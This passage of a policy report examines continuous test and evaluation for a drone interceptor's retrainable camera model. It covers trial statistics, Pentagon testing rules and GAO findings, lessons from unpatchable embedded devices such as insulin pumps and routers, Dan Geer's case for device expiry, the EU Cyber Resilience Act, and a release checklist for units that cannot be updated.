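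Reports from the field may be misleading as well as scarce. Suppose the single-use interceptors meet 1,000 non-targets and wrongly attack 20. Those 20 destroy themselves and their recordings, while the other 980 turn away and come down on empty ground. If staff recover all 980 and identify what each one met, every record will show a correct rejection, and the error rate will appear to be zero when it is actually 2%, twice the limit. Because the link is lost, staff will learn of the 20 mistakes only if somebody saw them from the ground, where people can easily overlook a dead goose. A plan for such a weapon would have to replace these reports with regular flights against known objects, and permission to keep updating the model should lapse if those flights don't take place.

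## Retesting every new version instead of certifying once

If officials approve a change plan in advance, the army can replace the interceptor's camera model without a new senior review each time, but testers still have to examine every version. Under continuous test and evaluation, this work repeats for as long as the weapon is in service, with a new round whenever the model, its use or its surroundings change.

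### One round of the cycle

Suppose an opponent begins flying a drone with long, thin wings like a glider's. The army might respond as follows, with illustrative times:

1. **Collect field data.** Staff film attacks from the ground, recover interceptors that turned away, and log what flies near the base.
2. **Detect a trigger.** The plan calls for retraining if at least 4 of the last 10 hostile drones got past the interceptors. At the usual detection rate of 90%, this happens by chance about 1% of the time. If the new wings have cut detection to 40%, it happens about 95% of the time.
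3. **Retrain.** The maker adds pictures of the new drone and trains a new version, which takes 3 days.
4. **Run regression tests.** Testers repeat earlier encounters to find out whether the model still rejects gulls and light aeroplanes.
5. **Test what is new.** Testers fly the interceptor at copies of the new drone, and also at real gliders, which the retrained model may now mistake for it. Together with the regression tests, this takes 10 days.
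6. **Approve.** An official compares the results with criteria from the change plan, which takes a day.
7. **Install.** Technicians update 50 interceptors a day and finish all 500 in 10 days.
8. **Record.** Staff log the version number, the training data, the results and which units carry the new model. They keep the previous version in case they need to reinstall it.

The whole round takes 24 days, but crews can benefit sooner by launching updated interceptors first. If they launch fewer than 50 a day, every launch after the first day of installation can use the new model, so the base waits 15 days for it.

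Changes that the opponent didn't cause can also trigger a retest. If the maker buys lenses from a new supplier, or the army moves the interceptors to a base by the sea, the camera's pictures change, and the system needs new tests even though the model is the same.

### Which old evidence carries over

Retraining changes the model's parameters but leaves much of the interceptor alone. Some of the earlier evidence therefore still applies:

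| Earlier evidence | After retraining |
| --- | --- |
| Tests showing how sharply the interceptor can turn | Still valid if the airframe and steering software are the same |
| Proof that it can't attack in the first five frames | Still valid, because it depends on the running-score formula and the attack threshold |
| Recordings of past encounters | Reusable as test inputs, but the old model's answers say nothing about the new model |
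| 299 clean trials | No longer enough by themselves to support the 1% claim |
| Finding that the onboard monitor stops 80% of wrong acceptances | Needs measuring again, because the new model may make different mistakes |

To justify giving the old 299 trials partial credit, a programme needs a history showing how often the successor to a good version was also good. A young programme doesn't have one, and it can't work out the right amount of credit from the trials alone. If it counted each old trial as a fifth of a new one, for example, the 299 would be worth about 60, and the new version would need only about 240 of its own.

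### Comparing two versions on the same encounters

Testers can save many more flights by giving the old and new versions the same encounters. Suppose both versions detect about 90% of hostile drones and disagree on 4% of them. The testers want to measure the change in detection rate to within 3 percentage points, at 95% confidence. If each version faces its own random sample of drones, they need about 770 flights per version, because one version may happen to draw harder drones. If both face the same drones, about 170 encounters are enough.

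Only the disagreements matter in such a comparison. Let $b$ be the number of encounters that only the new version gets wrong, $c$ the number that only the old version gets wrong, and $n$ the total. The change in the error rate, with its approximate margin, is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

The more often the two versions agree, the smaller the margin becomes.

One interceptor can carry both the old and new models during a trial, with the old one in control while the new one's decisions are only recorded. This works until the old model turns the interceptor away from something the new one was still examining. Testers then have to repeat that encounter with the new model in control.

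Pairing helps much less with the claim about wrong acceptances. Suppose 598 clean trials have shown that the old version wrongly accepts fewer than 0.5% of non-targets. To conclude that the new version stays below 1%, testers would need another 598 encounters in which it made no mistake that the old version had avoided. Testing the 1% claim directly would take only 299 fresh trials. Paired comparison is therefore a good way to measure detection and look for new faults, but it doesn't replace the fresh trials.

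### Twelve versions a year

If the maker releases a new version every month and each needs 299 fresh trials, the programme needs

$$12 \times 299 = 3{,}588$$

trials a year. That is nearly ten flights a day, and at the illustrative $30,000 each it would cost about $108 million.

Each test also has a 5% chance of passing a version whose true wrong-acceptance rate is exactly 1%, the point at which it fails its claim. If all twelve versions were that bad, the chance of at least one wrong pass during the year would be

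$$1-0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

or 46%. To bring it back down to 5%, the army would need 543 clean trials per version, or 6,516 a year, at a cost of about $195 million.

The 46% is a worst case, since a maker whose versions all have error rates well below the limit has no bad versions that could pass by mistake. But frequent testing also rejects some good versions. A version that wrongly accepts only 0.1% of non-targets has a 74% chance of getting through 299 trials without a mistake. If every version were that good, about three of the twelve would still fail, and the base would keep using the previous model.

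These figures are a reason not to update on a fixed schedule. At the countermeasure rate that gave the interceptor its short shelf life, an army that retrained only when new countermeasures appeared would test a little over four versions a year for about $39 million, and the worst-case chance of a wrong pass would be about 20%.

### How a test set wears out

Testers can save work by recording a set of encounters once and replaying it to every new version, but the results become harder to interpret once the maker knows which encounters a version failed. Suppose testers tell the maker that version 3 wrongly accepted two helicopters in fog. The maker adds pictures of helicopters in fog to the training data, and version 4 passes. The same test set can't show whether version 4 is better at recognising helicopters or has only learned to handle those two encounters.

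Even a bare "pass" or "fail" gives the maker some information. Before testing starts, the maker has one version 1 to submit. It may submit either of two versions 2, depending on whether version 1 passed, any of four versions 3, and so on, so there are $2^{k-1}$ possible versions at step $k$. The test set has to be large enough that even the luckiest bad version among them would probably fail:

$$2^{k-1}(0.99)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \approx 299 + 69(k-1)$$

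Each pass-or-fail answer therefore uses up about 69 encounters' worth of evidence. If testers start with 299 recorded encounters and add 69 new ones for each later version, they test the twelfth version on 1,058. The army then flies 1,058 trials in the year, at a cost of about $32 million, instead of 3,588, and each version's chance of wrongly passing is still limited to 5%.

The saving depends on strict secrecy. If testers reveal which encounters a version failed, the maker can train on them and the formula no longer applies. The set also becomes harder to pass without a mistake as it grows. A version with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass all 1,058 encounters only about 35% of the time. A practical programme would have to allow a few mistakes and use an even larger set.

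The Department of Defense addresses part of this problem in its manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, DoD Manual 5000.101. Under the manual, developers and testers share one test set to evaluate the model consistently, and testers withhold a second, independent set. The manual says testing may include making the independent set more comprehensive over time, but doesn't require it. Requirements and test plans should define how the set grows, but the manual doesn't give a number of encounters per version.

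Test sets also go out of date. A two-year-old recording may still be secret but show only drones that the opponent no longer flies. Testers should move such recordings into the shared set, where developers can use them for regression tests, and replace them with current ones.

### Threat files, the older military model

Air forces have run a similar cycle for decades. A military aircraft compares the radar signals it picks up with a threat file, which lists the frequency, pulse length and other features of known radars. When an opponent introduces a new radar, specialists record its signal, add an entry for it, and test the revised file against simulated signals in a laboratory. Ground crews then load the file between flights. The F-35 fighter relies on such files, called mission data, to help identify what its sensors detect.

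How long this takes depends on the change. Correcting the entry for a known radar is usually a smaller job than inventing a way to jam a new one. The former DARPA director said a new technique could take months or even years to reach the fleet, so the interceptor's 24 days would be fast by comparison.

Specialists can read a threat file and see where a new entry overlaps an old one. If the file lists one radar at 9.0 to 9.2 gigahertz and a specialist adds another at 9.15 to 9.35, the two overlap between 9.15 and 9.2, so testers should check signals in that range especially carefully. Old test results for an unchanged entry at 3 gigahertz still apply if the software compares each signal with each entry separately. Retraining a camera model, by contrast, can alter any of its parameters, and nobody can tell from the list of changes whether the model has become worse at recognising gulls.

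The army should therefore copy how threat-file updates are organised, but it should not assume that it can test as selectively. It could keep a permanent laboratory and staff ready for the next change. It could also store the camera model separately from the steering software and the onboard monitor. Technicians could then replace the model without changing the other two, and more of the earlier evidence would still apply.

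### What the Pentagon requires and what it does

On paper, the Department of Defense already requires most of the cycle. Its manual says that operational testing must keep pace with "the development cadence of the AI model" and continue after fielding. Programme managers must write criteria that trigger new tests. Test plans must state when, how and how often the model will be trained, and which regression tests will follow. Testers must automate as much as possible, detect changes in the incoming data promptly, and support reverting to an earlier version. These rules add practical detail to the monitoring that the directive on weapon autonomy requires.

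The manual doesn't cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The department plans to add both when test methods mature. A jammer that used reinforcement learning to find out which techniques silence a radio would therefore fall outside the manual, although it might need repeated testing more than a frozen model does.

The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing AI describes a broader change, called test and evaluation "as a continuum". Testing would become a "campaign of learning" that starts before a formal programme exists, informs decisions throughout, and continues to check systems in the field, rather than a series of separate events held mostly after the design is complete. The idea suits the interceptor well because its testers would know the model and own the recordings before the first countermeasure appeared.

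The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in December 2025 that the continuum was neither in policy nor in use across the department. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the Pentagon's general testing policies require iterative test plans for programmes on its software acquisition route, but not for the two routes that account for most weapons spending. The manual goes further for AI-enabled systems, but programmes building them still depend on the same contracts and test organisations.

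Contracts may be the more immediate obstacle. Air Force testers told GAO that obtaining data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Officials from nearly half the eight programmes GAO examined said they had not asked testers for input while writing their acquisition strategies. If the interceptor's contract doesn't give testers access to each new version, a cycle that should take 24 days could easily take longer than the model's useful life. The manual tells testers to help write access to trained parameters into contracts, which is much easier to do before anyone signs.

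The Pentagon has also been reducing test oversight. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office of the chief operational tester to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. A memorandum that November called for less test oversight, simpler test requirements and better test infrastructure. GAO did not assess the November changes, so its report can't show whether better infrastructure will make up for weaker oversight. But the directive on weapon autonomy requires the same office to decide which changes need operational tests, and frequent updates will require more of those decisions.

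A small test workforce can lengthen the cycle. Suppose three other programmes are ahead of the interceptor in the queue for a test team, and each needs the team for 10 days. The wait extends the interceptor's cycle from 24 days to 54, the same delay that a separate 30-day senior review of each version would cause.

AI oversight is also short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division in charge of "responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to safe and trustworthy AI, had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete. A council meant to solve problems shared across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, says the department had reported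 378 uses of AI as of February. Three people can't follow that many closely, although the plan leaves most of the work to the services and agencies that run the projects.

In the October report's survey, three of ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. KJZZ adds that six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, and that four said their requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI guidelines. Ten answers are too few to estimate how common this is. Even if GAO had chosen the projects at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some projects were also at an early stage, when a team may not yet have planned its monitoring. The answers are still worrying for a programme that depends on retesting, because a team must monitor its model to notice the events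 that should trigger a retest.

### The case for speed

Supporters of faster fielding have a strong case. Major American weapons programmes now expect to take more than 12 years to deliver an initial capability, and GAO points out that each month of delay keeps troops on older equipment for longer. Vincent reports that unauthorised drones have already been flying over American bases in growing numbers. Hegseth argued in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

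The same reasoning applies to each update. Suppose ten of the glider-like drones attack during the ten days of testing. The old model stops four and the new one would have stopped nine, so waiting for the results lets five more drones through. If air traffic control has already cleared all crewed aircraft from the area, the new model mainly endangers geese, and a commander could reasonably want to use it at once.

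However, testing is often blamed for delays that began elsewhere. GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine". Programmes start with unrealistic assumptions, and tests expose the resulting problems, which would otherwise stay in the weapon. The schedule then slips while engineers fix them.

The Pentagon's September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems limits repeat safety reviews, among other measures intended to remove delays. Whether this limit helps or harms the interceptor depends on what counts as a material change. A sensible change plan would treat every retrained model as materially changed until the regression tests are complete. According to ExecutiveGov, a requester who gets no answer within 30 days must notify the defense secretary's front office. The interceptor's 24-day cycle would fit within those 30 days if the test team were available.

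When commanders face the same threat, the memorandum also requires officials to use test results that another service or agency has already accepted. Reusing results could save a lot of money when the model and the conditions match. But Navy tests of version 7 over open sea would offer little support for using version 8 over a forest. Officials therefore need the version number and the operational design domain along with the results.

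Its provision for interim approvals may be the most useful. When tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials are to issue conditional or time-limited approvals while staff finish the longer-term paperwork. The army could apply the same idea to the trials. After 90 clean trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that the wrong-acceptance rate is below about 3.3%. That limit is too high for ordinary traffic but may be acceptable for two weeks in cleared airspace. At 30 flights a day, crews would get the new model after 3 days of testing instead of 10, while testers completed the remaining 209 trials. The approval should lapse automatically if any of those trials fails or the airspace reopens.

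Some delays can be reduced without accepting more risk. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends adapting test-safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because failed tests of uncrewed and crewed machines endanger people in different ways. The interceptor could then fly against replicas of hostile drones over an empty range under simpler rules, while flights near occupied aircraft would still follow the strict ones.

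### Weapons that send nothing back

The cycle can improve only interceptors that are still on the ground, however fast it becomes. If crews launch five a day, 70 interceptors take off with a known weakness during the 14 days of retraining, testing and approval, and nobody can correct them in flight.

Field data can also push retraining in the wrong direction. Only interceptors that turn away keep their recordings, so every identification error that staff recover is a hostile drone that the model misidentified as harmless. Retraining on those errors teaches the model to accept more objects as targets. The recordings that would teach it to accept fewer, such as those from attacks on light aeroplanes, are lost. Over several versions, detection could improve while the wrong-acceptance rate gradually rose.

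The army can counteract this by flying interceptors at known birds and aircraft and adding the recordings to the training data. During these flights the interceptor should turn away at the last moment and send its pictures over an unjammed link, so that staff also have a record of when it would have attacked. Testers should hold back some of these recordings from training to test the next version.

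## Planning for units that will never be updated

Continuous testing can produce a better camera model, but the army can install it only on interceptors that its technicians can reach. Suppose the army gives 100 of its 500 interceptors to an ally and the maker then goes out of business. Those 100 may keep their original model until somebody launches or scraps them. Makers of embedded devices (products with a built-in computer, such as routers and insulin pumps) have faced this problem for decades.

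### Why some devices can't be patched

Some devices keep their program in read-only memory, which the factory writes once. Others have rewritable memory but no connector or radio link for loading a new program. A patch can also cost more per unit than the device itself. If retesting and recertifying a $40 thermostat costs $500,000 and 5,000 of them remain in use, the patch costs $100 per thermostat.

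Sometimes nobody can write a patch. In *Heartbleed as Metaphor* (Lawfare, 2014), the security specialist Dan Geer warned that a maker may not know exactly what went into a device once its model year is over, and may close before its devices stop working. In *Embedded Systems Security*, Gettys (2014) contrasted phones and laptops, which people replace often and have learned to keep updated, with long-lived connected products such as thermostats. He had measured the age of the software on cheap home routers, which averaged four to five years.

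### Pumps, cameras and shared network code

In June 2019 Medtronic recalled several older models of its MiniMed insulin pump because a stranger nearby could connect to them by radio and change the dose. The oldest model had received clearance in 1999. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and too little can let acids build up in the blood. According to the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), Medtronic could not update the pumps to remove the risk. The agency knew of no patients harmed. MedTech Dive reports that some pumps with newer software were secure.

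The only real remedy was a different pump, and Medtronic offered replacements to an estimated 4,000 American patients, according to the American Hospital Association (2019). The FDA told patients who were waiting for one to keep their current pump within their control, keep its serial number private and cancel any dose they hadn't intended.

Medtronic also had trouble finding the pumps. Healio (2019) reports that the company had to work with distributors to identify more patients who might be using them. Medtronic contacted customers again in January 2023. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT522K Insulin Pump* (2020) covers a model with only 38 units in commerce. That recall was still open in June 2026, seven years after it began, so Medtronic had not yet corrected or removed every unit.

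In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. Its operators used the devices to flood other computers with traffic. Restarting a device removed the malware, but the device was soon reinfected unless the owner changed the password. On some cameras the owner couldn't change it, because the maker had written it permanently into the software. Those owners could only disconnect the camera or put it behind a firewall.

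Flaws in shared code are harder to trace. In 2019 the security firm Armis announced URGENT/11, 11 flaws in network software that many manufacturers had built into medical, industrial and office equipment. Armis estimated that 200 million devices were vulnerable. The supplier issued patches, but each manufacturer then had to adapt them to its own products, and some were using old copies that nobody supported any longer. A hospital might not know that its equipment contained the code.

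In 2017, about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in American patients had a security weakness, and replacing them would have meant surgery. Patients could visit a clinic instead, where staff installed new software by holding a radio wand over the chest for about three minutes. The update carried a small risk of malfunction, so doctors and patients had to decide whether it was worthwhile. An update channel therefore only has to work where the device can be serviced, and for a stored interceptor, a connector that a technician can reach is enough.

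### Geer's choice between updates and a fixed end of life

In *Trends in cyber security*, a 2013 talk to American intelligence officials at the agency that runs US spy satellites, Geer asked whether embedded devices should destroy themselves at some age, or whether remote management should be a condition of deploying them. He developed the argument in 2014 at the Black Hat security conference, in a talk that Kill Screen reproduces.

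If a device has no remote-management interface, repairing a flaw discovered late means visiting every unit. There will be too many to visit, and some will be lost or out of reach. If a device does have such an interface, skilled opponents will attack it and use it to keep control of the device without the owner noticing. Geer concluded that a device without the interface must be certain to stop working by a fixed time, and that a device with one must be able to refuse a command.

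In *OPENSSL FREAK*, a 2015 mailing-list discussion, Geer preferred a "keep-alive" to a kill switch. A device with a keep-alive stops unless somebody renews its permission to run, so it goes out of use if its maker closes. A device with a kill switch would keep running, because nobody would order it to stop.

### Waste, false alarms and bad timing

Leichter (2015), in *OPENSSL FREAK*, replied that buyers would see forced expiry as a trick to make them replace working products, and that they would often be right. A mailing-list exchange from Walton (2014) contains the same complaint and the retort that the alternative is "planned unsafety".

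Leichter's point about timing is stronger. Attackers may break a device six months into a five-year life, and it is then far more dangerous than a device with no expiry date and no known attack. Suppose attackers break a certain product after four years on average, at a constant rate, and nobody can patch it. If people use it for $T$ years, the average time they spend using it after the break is

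$$T - 4\left(1-e^{-T/4}\right)$$

years. That is 6.3 years if they keep it for ten, and 2.1 if it stops working after five. Forced expiry costs them five years of use, of which about 4.2 would have been unsafe. This supports Geer, but 2.1 unsafe years remain, so the maker also needs a way to withdraw the product early.

Leichter also thought that armed forces would reject a device that might shut itself down during a battle. The interceptor could check its expiry date only before launch, so that expiry could not shut it down in flight. A base's whole stock might still be locked during a raid, so the commander needs an override for use when air traffic control has cleared crewed aircraft from the area.

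A commenter on Slashdot (2014) worried that a false time signal could switch off a hundred thousand devices at once. The interceptor should therefore take the date from an internal clock that technicians set, and never from satellite signals that an opponent can fake.

Expiry can disable some of a device's functions and leave the rest working. ianG (2015), in *OPENSSL FREAK*, suggested that it might turn off only the networking. An expired interceptor could similarly lose only its permission to attack without a radio link. While the link worked, an operator could still look at the camera picture and approve the target.

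### What the law requires

European legislators mostly chose updates over forced expiry. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must:

- handle security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if that is shorter, and for longer if people are likely to keep it longer;
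- keep each security update available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer;
- tell buyers the month and year in which support ends;
- correct, withdraw or recall a product that they learn does not comply during the support period.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The reporting duty started earlier than the others, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, including products already on the market. The other duties apply to products sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

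The Act doesn't rule out a device that cannot take updates. A manufacturer who considers the update requirement inapplicable must justify this in writing and deal with the risk another way, for example by limiting the product to trusted environments. When support ends, the device may keep running, and the manufacturer only has to notify users, where that is technically feasible.

A manufacturer that is closing must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but the Act does not require it to set money aside for replacements. The Act encourages manufacturers to consider releasing their source code when support ends. Geer wanted to make this release compulsory for abandoned software.

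Products made exclusively for defence fall outside the Act, so it doesn't protect the army. Medical devices are also outside it because they have their own rules. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has since 2023 required makers of internet-capable medical devices to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale. They must also list the device's software components and make patches available, including urgent ones for critical flaws. A company would probably struggle to get a new pump approved under these rules if nobody could update it. (The change plans that the FDA approves in advance are a separate matter, because they cover intended changes to how a device performs.)

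These are security laws, and they only partly cover a model's mistakes. The European Union defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. If the interceptor's makers sold their camera model to a civilian airport, fooling it with a printed pattern might count as exploiting a vulnerability, but the model's failure to recognise a new type of air taxi would not.

### Why a model is harder to repair than software

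Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in widely used encryption software, could be fixed by correcting a single line of code, but getting the correction onto every affected machine was hard. A camera model's mistakes can't be fixed by correcting a line of code, so its makers have to retrain it and risk new mistakes elsewhere.

Fixing a flaw also helps less when many others remain. At Black Hat, Geer discussed the security writer Bruce Schneier's question of whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing one of six flaws in a program removes about 17% of an attacker's opportunities, while fixing one of 6,000 removes less than 0.02%. Geer believed flaws in ordinary software were scarce enough for a determined government to buy up and publish, but said machine-written code might change his view.

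A trained model appears to have many weaknesses, since researchers keep finding new patterns that fool detectors and no known training method removes every weakness. A promise to fix problems after release is therefore worth less for a model than for a router, and officials should give more weight to expiry dates and physical limits such as the interceptor's size check.

The other remedies for old devices also work less well for the interceptor. Disconnecting a router protects it from remote attack, but disconnecting the interceptor wouldn't help its camera model recognise a new aircraft. Volunteers can write patches for an abandoned router if its source code is published, but publishing a weapon's model parameters would let opponents search for its blind spots. The army could instead require the maker to deposit the training data, software and test records with a trusted third party, who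 would release them to the army if the maker closed.

The army is better placed than Medtronic to know where each unit is, because it buys and stores the interceptors itself.

### A language model built into a chip

Some companies are now putting models into hardware permanently. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic describes the HC1, a chip from his Toronto company Taalas with the parameters of the language model Llama 3.1 8B wired into it. He claims that the chip runs nearly ten times as fast as current alternatives and uses a tenth of the power. However, such a chip can run only the model built into it, according to HotHardware's *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon*.

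Taalas offers the HC1 through a chatbot demonstration and an online service, so the company can still reach the hardware to monitor it, switch it off or replace the board. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the HC1 a technology demonstrator. In August, AMD agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and it plans to combine the technology with its own processors (AMD, 2026). Neither company has announced a weapon or a household device that uses the technology, but small size and low power consumption would be attractive in both.

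Even this model can still change. The chip accepts low-rank adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust the effect of the fixed ones. If $W$ is a fixed table of parameters, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 and an adapter of rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% as many as $W$. An official who hears that a model is "in silicon" should therefore ask who can change the adapters. They might provide a useful way to update the device, but an attacker could use them too, and changing one means testing the model again.

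Bajic also acknowledges that storing the parameters at low precision made the model's answers somewhat worse, so testers would need to examine the chip itself.

A hard-wired interceptor would also respond slowly to new countermeasures. Bajic says that Taalas can turn a new model into hardware in two months. Adding 60 days to the interceptor's 24-day cycle makes 84 days. If a new countermeasure arrives on average 60 days after each repair, the interceptors are exposed for

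$$\frac{84}{60+84} \approx 58\%$$

of the time, compared with 29% when technicians can load a new model into ordinary memory. And this assumes that technicians can swap the chips as quickly as they can install software.

### A checklist for release

Even if reviewers reject permanently sealed models, some units may end up beyond the reach of updates, like the 100 that went to an ally. Before release, an official can ask for four things:

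| Requirement | What the army needs | How an official can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry enforced on the device | A lock that blocks launch when a permit runs out | Set the clock forward on a few units and try to launch them |
| Inventory | The serial number, model version, holder and location of every unit | Pick units at random and ask staff to produce them |
| Means of withdrawal | Authority to order it, transport, and another defence to take over | Rehearse it at one base |
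| Named party who pays | A signed contract and money in reserve | Ask what happens if the maker closes |

The lock can work as a keep-alive even if the model can never change. Every few days, somebody checks for new countermeasures and aircraft types, and technicians then load a fresh permit into each interceptor. At two minutes per unit, renewing 500 permits takes about 17 hours. Renewing them every six days for a year takes about 1,000 hours, or roughly half of one technician's working year.

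Geer argued in his Lawfare essay that nobody can calculate when a product will fail if the danger is a thinking opponent rather than metal fatigue. That objection applies to the interceptor's shelf life of 6.3 days, and renewable permits also help with it. If the estimate proves too long, the army can stop renewing permits at once, whereas it couldn't change a date fixed at the factory. However, an ally may refuse a weapon that the army can disable by withholding a permit. The army would then have to either rely on the ally's own checks or keep the interceptors.

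The army should test its inventory by choosing 59 units at random from the register and having staff find them. If they find all 59, the army can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the register's entries are wrong. This test doesn't reveal units missing from the register, so inspectors should also pick interceptors off the shelves and check that they are listed.

A withdrawal order will work only if the base has something else to use. Medtronic could ask patients to give up their pumps because it offered them replacements. A commander with no guns or spare interceptors will be tempted to keep launching the faulty ones.

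Suppose replacing an interceptor costs $25,000 and there is a 30% chance that a fault will force the army to withdraw the whole stock within five years (both figures are illustrative). The expected cost is $7,500 per interceptor, which the army should add to the purchase price when it compares a sealed design with an updatable one. If a connector and rewritable memory would cost less than that and remove most of the risk, sealing the model saves no money. The reserve for replacements has to be much larger than the expected cost, because all 500 units share the same model and would need replacing together. Whoever has promised to pay must have $12.5 million available at once.
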